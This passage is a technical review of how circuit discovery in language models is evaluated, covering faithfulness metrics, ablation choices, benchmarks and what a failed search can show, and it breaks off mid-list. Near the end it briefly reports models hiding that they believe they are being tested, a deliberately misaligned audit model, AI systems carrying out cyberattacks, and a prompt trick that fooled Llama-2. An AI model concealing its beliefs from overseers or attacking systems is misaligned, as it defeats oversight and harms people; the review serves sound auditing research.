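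Checking completeness takes a lot of computation. The IOI circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only some of them. A simpler test for minimality removes one component at a time, but it would reject both heads in the third row because the circuit still works when only one of them is removed.

A faithfulness score can also fail to show that a circuit is missing heads that oppose the right answer. The IOI circuit has a logit difference of about 3.1, which is 87% of the model's 3.56. Without the two Negative Name Movers, the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.07, or 114% of the model's. Its distance from the model only grows from 0.46 to 0.51, even though a whole class of heads is missing.

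### How the ablation defines the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind a faithfulness test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths from input to output
- which replacement values to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
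- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

The seven earlier studies that they compare all used different combinations.

Miller and colleagues then varied the tests of three published circuits. Wang and colleagues got their 87% by replacing whole heads with mean values and keeping each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. The table shows how the IOI score changed when Miller and colleagues changed one part of this test.

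| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use values from another prompt instead of means | Lower |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only sentences where the right name comes second | Higher |

The first result is the biggest problem for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and the test that most closely matches this description makes the circuit appear to perform considerably better than the model.

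The second circuit completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the circuit did much better if they substituted mean values than if they substituted values from another prompt. The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, and its accuracy fell to 0% with values from another prompt. This is below the 33% expected from guessing because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablation supplied a wrong answer. The researchers who found this circuit were looking only for where the model recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't refute their finding.

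A small transformer with a known mechanism shows why there may be no single correct score for a discovered circuit. Researchers compiled it from a written program, rather than training it, to report what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, which puts the connection outside the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, which puts the connection inside.

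Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on this model and found that none fully recovered the right circuit. But the methods replaced values with ones from other prompts, while the reference circuit assumed replacement with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for the methods and the reference circuit, and adapted two of the methods to score connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The apparent errors, both missed and wrongly included connections, came partly from a mismatch between two definitions of the task.

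They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. If activations outside the IOI circuit are replaced with their means, the circuit only has to choose between names, because the means already contain the information that a name should come next. If they are replaced with zeros, the circuit must also work out that a name is needed. A component missing from the circuit found with mean ablation may therefore be a false negative only if the goal was to find a circuit that does both.

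### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can be unfaithful on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found IOI prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. They argue that a circuit should also do well in its worst cases, because very high and very low scores can cancel out in an average.

Some extreme scores are likely because each score divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which can be small. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, for an average of 138%. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average gives 89% instead. The second prompt's score is further from 100%, although the circuit's logit difference is closer to the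 model's there (0.5 away, compared with 1 on the first prompt).

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured how far the ratio of the circuit's effect to the model's effect was from 1. Most of the extreme scores in their experiments came from dividing by a model effect close to zero. For one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the distance was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger one. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts where the model's effect was large.

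This weakens the evidence that published circuits fail badly on particular prompts. But the wide spread that Miller and colleagues found among ordinary IOI prompts remains, and a small error can still matter if it changes the model's answer.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests that don't require a search over subsets:

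- *Equivalence* asks whether the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often.
- *Independence* removes the circuit and asks whether the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality* compares the effect of removing each of the circuit's connections with the effect of removing one that the researchers added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
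|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The independence test comes closest to checking whether the circuit is missing components. If the rest of the model still performs better on the prompts where the full model performs well, it may contain components that the circuit should have included. But the two performances could also be correlated because some names are easier to predict for reasons unrelated to IOI.

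The equivalence test is very strict, because a circuit that does even slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails. Passing either of these two tests means only that the data didn't show a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

Shi and colleagues count about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and half of the later-year circuit's, as unnecessary because removing them has little effect on faithfulness. Some of those in the IOI circuit may instead belong to backups for the Name Movers, which would also appear unnecessary in a test that leaves the Name Movers in place.

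The published circuits did better when compared with random ones. The IOI and later-year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than removing random connections outside that circuit. For IOI and the later-year task, removing the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model with values from corrupted prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly found that ablating 26 heads did more damage than ablating all 144. In Shi and colleagues' tests, this pattern disappeared when they ablated with zeros instead, so the damage from removing a circuit is not by itself a good measure of the circuit's quality.

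### Several circuits for one task

A model with redundant parts can have several faithful circuits for the same task. Méloux and colleagues (2025) measured how common such alternatives are in networks small enough to check exhaustively. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small networks on logical functions and listed every valid explanation under two strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

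Both strategies produced many valid explanations. A network could contain several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size. A component's absence from one faithful circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits can look different even when they implement the same mechanism. In their largest model, Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits found with words of similar frequency had an average overlap of 0.385 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). For words of different frequencies, the overlap was 0.366, so changing word frequency altered the circuit only slightly more than repeating the search on new text did.

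Repeated searches with the same kind of words also found circuits with little overlap. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three searches. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average 99–102% as accurate on text from another search as on the text used to find them. Circuits transferred less well between word frequencies. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits found with common words scored 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

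Removing a circuit from the model reduced copying accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. The alternative circuits therefore seem to be variations around the shared core. If they were fully separate backups, removing one should have left another working.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and in these models the searches found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The tests might still miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

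The same study found that a common way of testing circuits hides missing connections. If a circuit contains any connection from a head, many studies leave all of that head's connections intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this lenient test with a strict one that keeps only the selected connections. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections shared by every frequency condition had an accuracy of about 0.12 under the strict test and 0.97 under the lenient one. With the lenient test alone, this incomplete circuit would have looked nearly sufficient.

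### New samples, new sentences and tied scores

Some variation between circuits comes from the search method. EAP-IG, the method by Hanna and colleagues that averages gradients over blends of two prompts, can return different circuits for different samples of the same kind of text. Wu, Tonin and Cevher trace part of this to how it combines the gradients. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the blend and to 1 in the second. The output rises by 2 for each unit of activation in the first half and doesn't respond in the second, so the activation contributes 1.8. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 1 by the total change of 1, which gives 1. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in its own half:

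$$2 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 1.8$$

CEAP and EAP-IG were both run on four samples of 1,000 prompts, for three tasks and four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped from sample to sample at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

A better score on one sentence structure doesn't show that a circuit works for others. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, with almost no overlap. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, since a task can be expressed in any number of ways.

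Given the Pythia results, low overlap alone doesn't show that two circuits compute different things. But changing the template alters the problem more than changing word frequency does, and Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 relies on different signals when the order of the names changes. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also report a case in which patching a circuit from one sentence into another was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones. A search with one template could miss components that the model uses only for others.

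The rule for comparing circuits can also make them appear to agree when they don't. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights forced to zero. The ten highest-ranked attention heads in each had an average overlap of 0.666, or about eight shared heads.

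But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, which was the same for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head. An overlap based on groups of connections was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance. The circuits and their scores did not change, so the apparent agreement about heads came almost entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

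### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Search algorithms use faithfulness to decide which connections to keep, and researchers use it to choose between finished circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often faithfulness ranks the worse of two circuits above the better one. They used four tasks with published circuits (IOI, later year, Python documentation and predicting the letters of acronyms) and ten smaller models built to contain known circuits.

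The researchers compared only circuits of equal size, so that no circuit could score higher just by keeping more of the model. They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts using KL divergence. On another 100 prompts, they replaced everything outside each circuit with values from other prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. For the later-year task, they counted correct answers instead. They considered a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness did worse on the second set of prompts.

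To test faithfulness without relying on a search method, the researchers first swapped random components in and out of the known circuits. Faithfulness scores still misranked 4.4–7.8% of the resulting pairs on the four published tasks. On the later-year task, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the researchers used zeros as replacement values instead of values from other prompts.

They then compared circuits from four search methods. Edge-SP, the only one not yet introduced, uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. For each of the four published tasks, the table gives the share of misranked pairs, followed by the average performance loss in those pairs.

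| Search method | Values from other prompts | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 44.1% (4.07 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10 points) | 37.6% (1.44 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87 points) | 39.9% (1.40 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96 points) | 42.9% (11.75 points) |

The loss of 11.75 percentage points is an outlier. Edge-SP's acronym circuits matched the model on only 33% of prompts on average, compared with 83–86% for the other methods, so its circuits probably differed more in quality. With values from other prompts, misranking was common but usually led to a loss of less than two points.

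The second test scores only the top answer, which could explain part of the disagreement, though Geng and colleagues found similar rates on these tasks when they also scored faithfulness by logit difference and by probability difference. The second test is itself an ablation test, so a circuit that scores better on it does better under one particular intervention and is not necessarily closer to the mechanism of the intact model.

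Geng and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to the ablation. The components inside a circuit still receive signals through connections outside it, and replacing those signals can disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. They looked for restorations that corrected the ranking on one set of prompts, then checked them on another. This worked for 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked when the ablation used values from other prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

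The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, though the check on new prompts guards against lucky successes. The result would be weaker evidence if restoring signals overturned correct rankings just as often. Still, it suggests that a circuit can score badly because it lacks supporting inputs, even if it contains the components that do the task. Those inputs count as missed parts only if the circuit is supposed to include the conditions it needs to work.

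### Have the methods improved?

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, offers the best case that they have. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed the prompts, models and measures so that researchers could compare methods directly. They define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the intact model scores 3, the ablated model −3 and the circuit 1.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

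To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit size, they test circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. Their main score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, and zero is the best score. A companion measure averages $f$ itself, so it rewards circuits that perform the task well. The distance penalizes a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

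| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG did best overall, and methods that learn which connections to keep were competitive where they were practical to run. Patching every connection individually gave the best result for IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02) but a poor one in the small Qwen2.5 model (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly there because the method was so slow that they had to use fewer prompts, and because measuring connections separately doesn't predict the effect of removing many together.

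The scores show that methods have become much better at finding small circuits that are faithful under this ablation, but they are weaker evidence that the methods find everything relevant. The benchmark doesn't test completeness, and including a redundant backup makes a circuit larger without necessarily making it more faithful. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to contain a known IOI circuit. The best method ranked the model's connections with an AUC of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, while the version of EAP-IG in the table reached 0.71.

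A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable inside a model. In 17 + 25, for example, adding the units produces a carry of 1. If a researcher replaces this carry with the 0 from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method scores well if swapping the features it selects changes the answer in this way.

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the model's vectors, which the benchmark calls neurons. For the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, neurons averaged 52% across layers and autoencoder features 41%. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 33% and 32%. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions, neurons did better in both models. These tests used publicly available autoencoders and variables the researchers chose in advance, so they don't show that the features are useless for discovering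 unexpected concepts.

Distributed alignment search usually scored highest. Most of the tests were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the subspace illusion less likely than in an MLP layer.

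## What a failed search can show

Faithfulness and the other circuit tests apply only to a candidate circuit. When a search finds no circuit, or none that passes, most of the conclusions a researcher could draw about the model need far more evidence than the failed search provides.

### Four negative claims

Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit behind some function and comes back empty-handed. The researcher could then make any of these claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it:

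1. This component has no effect here.
2. The search found no small circuit.
3. No small circuit exists.
4. The model lacks the function.

A patching experiment can directly support the claim that a component has no effect on one output measure, for one set of prompts and one replacement value, if the measurement is precise enough to rule out any effect that would matter. The statistical bound that Kramár and colleagues propose does this for many components at once. But such a result doesn't rule out redundancy, where other components can perform the same function.

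Showing that each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has no effect alone isn't enough to claim that a search found no small circuit. That claim also requires testing groups of components and stating the maximum size and minimum faithfulness for a circuit to count.

The claim that no small circuit exists also covers circuits that the search never tried. ACDC's circuit for the later-year task has 68 of GPT-2 small's approximately 32,000 edges, and there are more than $10^{200}$ sets of 68 edges, too many to check. Except in very small networks, the claim therefore needs evidence that the search would probably have found a small circuit if one existed. The claim also depends on the units searched, since a function spread over hundreds of heads might still depend on only a few directions in the residual stream.

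A model may have a function even if no small circuit implements it. Suppose 1,000 components each add 0.01 to a logit difference of 10. The best circuit of 50 components recovers only 5% of the difference, even though the full model does the task well.

If a model visibly does a task, a failed search cannot show that it lacks the function. Absence is a real possibility only for functions that nobody has observed, such as a hidden tendency to deceive, and for proposed intermediate steps in a computation. A search can find a hidden function only if the prompts activate it.

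### How far a null result should change someone's mind

How much a null result means depends mainly on how often the method finds circuits that are there. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a circuit of the relevant kind exists. Let $s$ be the detection rate, the share of real circuits that the method finds, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of cases without a circuit in which it reports one anyway. After a null result, the probability that a circuit exists is

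$$P(\text{circuit} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a method with a false-alarm rate of 10% is used to search 200 models for a circuit that half of them contain. It finds nothing in 90 of the 100 models without the circuit. If its detection rate is 60%, it also misses the circuit in 40 of the models that have it, so 40 of the 130 null results are wrong, or 31%. If its detection rate is 95%, only 5 of the 95 null results are wrong, or about 5%.

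The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

| Probability before the search | After a null, 60% detection | After a null, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% |

The probability ends at 5% in both cases, but for different reasons. With a starting probability of 50%, it ends low mainly because the search failed, whereas with a starting probability of 10%, the researcher already thought the circuit unlikely and the weak search added little evidence.

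The detection rate for a hidden function must include the chance that the prompts activate it. If they activate it half the time and the search finds 95% of active circuits, the overall detection rate is 47.5%. A null result then only lowers the probability that the function exists from 50% to 37%.

Repeating a search helps only if the second attempt can find what the first one missed. Two null results from independent methods with 60% detection rates would lower the probability that a circuit exists from 50% to 16%, and three would lower it to 8%. If the methods all miss the same circuits, the probability stays at 31%, where the first null result left it. Noising single heads with three different replacement values is closer to this second case, because all three versions miss the inputs to an OR gate.

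### Measuring the detection rate

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, can produce such models. The program specifies which parts do what, so a researcher can count how many of those parts a search recovers.

However, compiled models may be too easy a test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository, a collection of models for testing circuit discovery. In 99 of them, it was essentially zero (below 0.00001) for every component and input pair. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching the component changed the output.

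Tracr stores each variable of the program it compiles in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of different components therefore add up, unless some operation combines a component's output with something else that differs between the two prompts, as when a program compares two counts.

Interaction also hides redundant heads from noising, so a search could recover every circuit in those 99 programs and still miss most of the backup heads in a trained model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that compiled benchmarks probably don't reflect the interactions in real transformers. These benchmarks show whether a method works under favourable conditions, so a low score is a clear warning about the method.

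Researchers can also train a known circuit or behaviour into a model, as *MIB* and *AuditBench* do. The result is closer to an ordinary model, but the mechanism may still be neater or more concentrated than one that develops in ordinary training.

A third option is to run the same search, as a positive control, on a behaviour that researchers have already explained in the same model. If the search can't recover the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, its failure to find another circuit there is weak evidence that none exists. But published circuits are ones that somebody managed to find, so they are probably easier to detect than average.

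Each kind of component also needs its own detection rate. A search that finds all three Name Movers but none of the eight backups has a detection rate of 100% for Name Movers and 0% for backups, and an average would hide that difference.

To show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 95% of circuits, a researcher would have to test it on 59 known circuits, and the method would have to find them all. Those circuits would also have to resemble the one the researcher is looking for. The researcher would need to measure the false-alarm rate separately, for instance by running the method on layers with random weights. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search still returned a working direction in such layers.

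### Finding the parts without explaining them

Some well-known searches failed mainly at explanation. In 2023, researchers tried to work out how Llama-2 chat models obey an instruction not to say a certain word. One of their prompts asks for a truthful one-word answer, forbids the word "California", and then asks which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. On average, the odds of the right answer were more than 1,000 times lower when it was forbidden than when a wrong answer was.

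The researchers divided the final residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 contributions: the embedding, 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs. Of these, 35 (about 3%) were directly responsible for suppressing the word. The search found the components that write the suppression, but it left out the earlier components that determine what those 35 suppress.

The researchers then struggled to describe what the 35 components do. They set aside the seven MLPs because there was little earlier work on reverse-engineering them. The 28 heads differed in where they attended and what they wrote, and even the strongest followed unreliable rules. Some lowered the score of whatever they attended to, including words that weren't forbidden. The researchers used this to fool the model. When they forbade the irrelevant word "floor" but described the assistant as "from California", the model answered "Bay"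 instead of "California".

They suggested that the behaviour might be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it without running the whole model. Such messy rules make a short, accurate description less likely. But the researchers stopped before analysing the MLPs, so they didn't show that no such description exists. They also found no prompt that fooled the 70-billion-parameter version in the same way, although they didn't try very hard.

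Late in the project, the researchers discovered that their software library had converted the Llama-2 models incorrectly. The converted models' logits were wrong, but the models still wrote coherent text, so the error was easy to overlook. Correcting it barely changed the results, but a similar bug in another study could produce a null result that has nothing to do with the model.

A later project looked for complete explanations in GPT-2 small by tracing connections between sparse autoencoder features. It replicated a published algorithm that scores each feature by its activation times the gradient of the loss, then estimates how much of one feature's effect passes through another. The researchers reasoned that if the last feature before the output doesn't make sense, nothing that feeds into it can explain the answer.

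The top final feature matched the model's next token on only two of five prompts. One promoted a closing bracket after "Copyright (C", and the other "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". The three strongest features feeding into each of these did not help explain the prediction, since two had no clear meaning and one represented casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both prompts, which suggests that they are general features with no particular connection to either answer.

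The researchers concluded that features learned separately for each layer can't be combined into full explanations, but that features spanning several layers probably can. They cited Anthropic's account of how Claude adds two-digit numbers, which used a cross-layer transcoder. But that comparison changes the model, the task and the type of feature at once. Goodfire's experiment with the later-year task is a closer test because it used a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. It still found features that were hard to explain. The original five prompts show only that this search produced no satisfying explanation when judged by its strongest features.

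A search over learned features can also fail because the features represent the model poorly. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. In GPT-2's autoencoders, the average overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) was 0.37, or about 11 shared features, when one word was replaced with a synonym. It fell to 0.13, or about five shared features, when another model rephrased the whole sentence. In one example, features about workplace culture replaced features about cultivating a pathogen, although the sentence's meaning had not changed.

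Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed after 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff retrained one autoencoder to stay close to the model on altered inputs, which reduced the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features under every alteration they considered. An auditor who doesn't find a "pathogen" feature should at least repeat the search on paraphrases.

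### When several searches find nothing

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* made an unusually direct search for backup circuits. Its prompts were beginnings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. The researchers first found circuits in four models that restored at least 85% of the preference for the right kind of noun. They then removed each circuit and searched for a replacement, but the best new circuit recovered no more than 0.04% of the preference in any model. When they removed only the 20 top-ranked connections, the best new circuit recovered less than 6%.

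This null result has a positive control, because the same procedure had already found a circuit for the same behaviour in the same model. The result is strong evidence against a second, independent route, but weaker evidence against backups that share an early step with the original circuit. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Removing that connection would disable any backup that needs the same information.

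The IOI circuit has the same structure. Wang and colleagues found the backups after removing only the Name Movers. If they had also removed the Duplicate Token and S-Inhibition heads, the backups would probably have lost the signal that determines which name they copy. Removing one stage at a time, as in conditional co-ablation, avoids this problem.

The animacy researchers acknowledge that a backup might appear with other prompts, another objective or a much larger set of connections. They also ran a transfer test that used different sentences, with named people or things as answers. The original circuits handled 5–52% of these prompt pairs correctly, while the full models handled 84–94%, so other parts of the models must contribute to animacy for these prompts.

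*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) combined three kinds of intervention on models trained on biological data. One of the models, Geneformer, is a transformer that takes the activity of genes in a single cell as input, with genes as tokens. Some biologists read its attention weights as evidence of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov used the weights to predict which genes' activity would change after experimenters suppressed another gene. He then disabled the heads whose attention best matched a database of known regulatory links, and measured the AUC of the predictions, where 0.5 is chance.

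| Intervention | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Zero the 5 best-matching heads | 0.704 |
| Zero the 50 best-matching heads | 0.701 |
| Make attention uniform in the 10 best-matching heads | 0.703 |
| Remove the MLP outputs of layers 13–15 | 0.704 |
| Zero 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Only the random heads in this table caused a statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov argues that because three kinds of intervention agree, it is unlikely that any subset of heads holds a concentrated regulatory signal. Kendiukhov also checked that the interventions had worked by measuring changes in the model's internal vectors. All of the interventions changed these vectors, and intervening on the best-matching heads changed the model's output 23 times as much as intervening on random heads.

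That check rules out an ablation that does nothing, but the ablation must also be able to affect the quantity being measured. The baseline of 0.704 is the same as the AUC for attention weights in layer 13. If Kendiukhov took the predictions from that layer after each intervention, removing the MLPs of layers 13–15 could not have affected them, because those MLPs act after layer 13 has computed its attention. Zeroing every head in layer 14, which also left the AUC exactly unchanged, could not have affected them either.

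Layer position could also explain why the random heads mattered more. The heads that match the database best tend to be in late layers, while random ones come from throughout the model. Random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison.

Kendiukhov acknowledges that no decisive positive control exists, so the null results could be due to the test rather than the model. The analysis did detect above-chance signals for 7 of 18 regulatory genes, which is partial evidence that it is sensitive.

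Another null result in the same study is better supported. Simple statistics about each gene, such as how much its activity varies, predicted the affected genes with an AUC of 0.895. Adding attention weights changed the AUC by −0.0004 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0). The data covered almost 560,000 gene pairs, enough to detect even a very small improvement. The attention weights therefore added almost nothing to these predictions, but Kendiukhov does not conclude that Geneformer as a whole lacks information about gene regulation.

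### A missing step and a rival explanation

A null result is more convincing when the researchers also find what the model does instead. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether bananas are yellow. They expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

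Instead, the researchers found two sets of attention heads that compare the stated colour with the banana directly. Interactions between "yellow" and "banana" features made the concordance heads attend more to "banana" and the discordance heads attend less. With "red", the pattern reversed. Each set then passed on a different signal, which led to "Yes" or "No".

To test this, the researchers changed the features that determine where these heads attend. On the question about yellow, they strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either type was also enough to change an answer.

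The same concordance heads seem to check sums. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model also showed no clear sign of calculating 23 first. Features at "23" that represent numbers five apart interacted with the "5" in the question, which raised the heads' attention. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reversed the effect.

The rival mechanism makes the missing step less likely, because the model can answer correctly without it, but doesn't rule it out. The model might also work out the colour through another route that contributes little to these answers, or that the features fail to capture. A useful control would be to ask the model to name the colour of a banana, which it can't do by checking a colour in the question. If the same features revealed the calculation there but not in the yes-or-no question, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't perform the calculation when answering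 yes or no.

### Three responses to failure

Some researchers see these failures as a reason to build better tools. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. A full inventory of a model's knowledge would also imply what the model doesn't know, so the tools would need very high detection rates.

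In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and that many attributed this to superposition. Cammarata once accepted that explanation but now blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. Cammarata reports that in a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

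This is a good argument against treating an early failure as a permanent limit. But much of the improvement came from changing the network, so it doesn't show that better tools alone would have made the original neurons clear. Cammarata also presents the broader theory as a working hypothesis. Replying to Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts researchers use. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in new situations, but a neuron that makes sense on familiar text may not make sense in those situations.

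Others think that many behaviours have no compact explanation for a tool to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a model with terabytes of weights can't be reduced to a description short enough for a person to grasp. If it could, developers could probably replace the model with something much simpler. Any short description would also leave out rare cases, which are often the risky ones. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracing every molecule.

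The "Bay" answer from Llama-2 is the kind of rare case they have in mind. But their argument about size applies to explaining a whole model, and one function can have a short explanation even if the whole model doesn't. The heads that perform IOI are a small part of GPT-2 small, and researchers can describe most of their roles in a few sentences.

A failed search doesn't show whether the tools are too weak or the function has no compact explanation, because either would lead to failure. If a method reliably recovers known circuits of similar size and redundancy in the same model, weak tools become a less likely explanation for its failures elsewhere.

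A third group prefers to judge methods by their practical use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for those problems. The paper also recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, and turning to complex ones only when these fail. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that someone is testing it. Simple steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, worked better in that study than more complex methods.

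Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey writes that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that Claude and other AI systems have taken harmful actions, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and someone has to investigate why. Such an investigation starts from a known event, so it can succeed without a complete account of the model.

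One of the newer tools translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported this finding. Automated investigators also did better with the tool than without it on a benchmark that uses a deliberately misaligned model.

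Practical tests of this kind give clearer feedback than a researcher's sense of having understood something. They can also yield a detection rate when the hidden behaviour is known in advance. But a tool can be very useful for finding problems and still be a poor way to rule them out. A method that finds 60% of hidden behaviours is preferable to one that finds 40%, but if it finds nothing, the earlier calculation still gives a 31% chance that a hidden behaviour is present.

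### What a negative report should state

At a minimum, a report of a failed search should include:

- **The claim.** Which of the four negative claims the researcher is making, and about which model and function.
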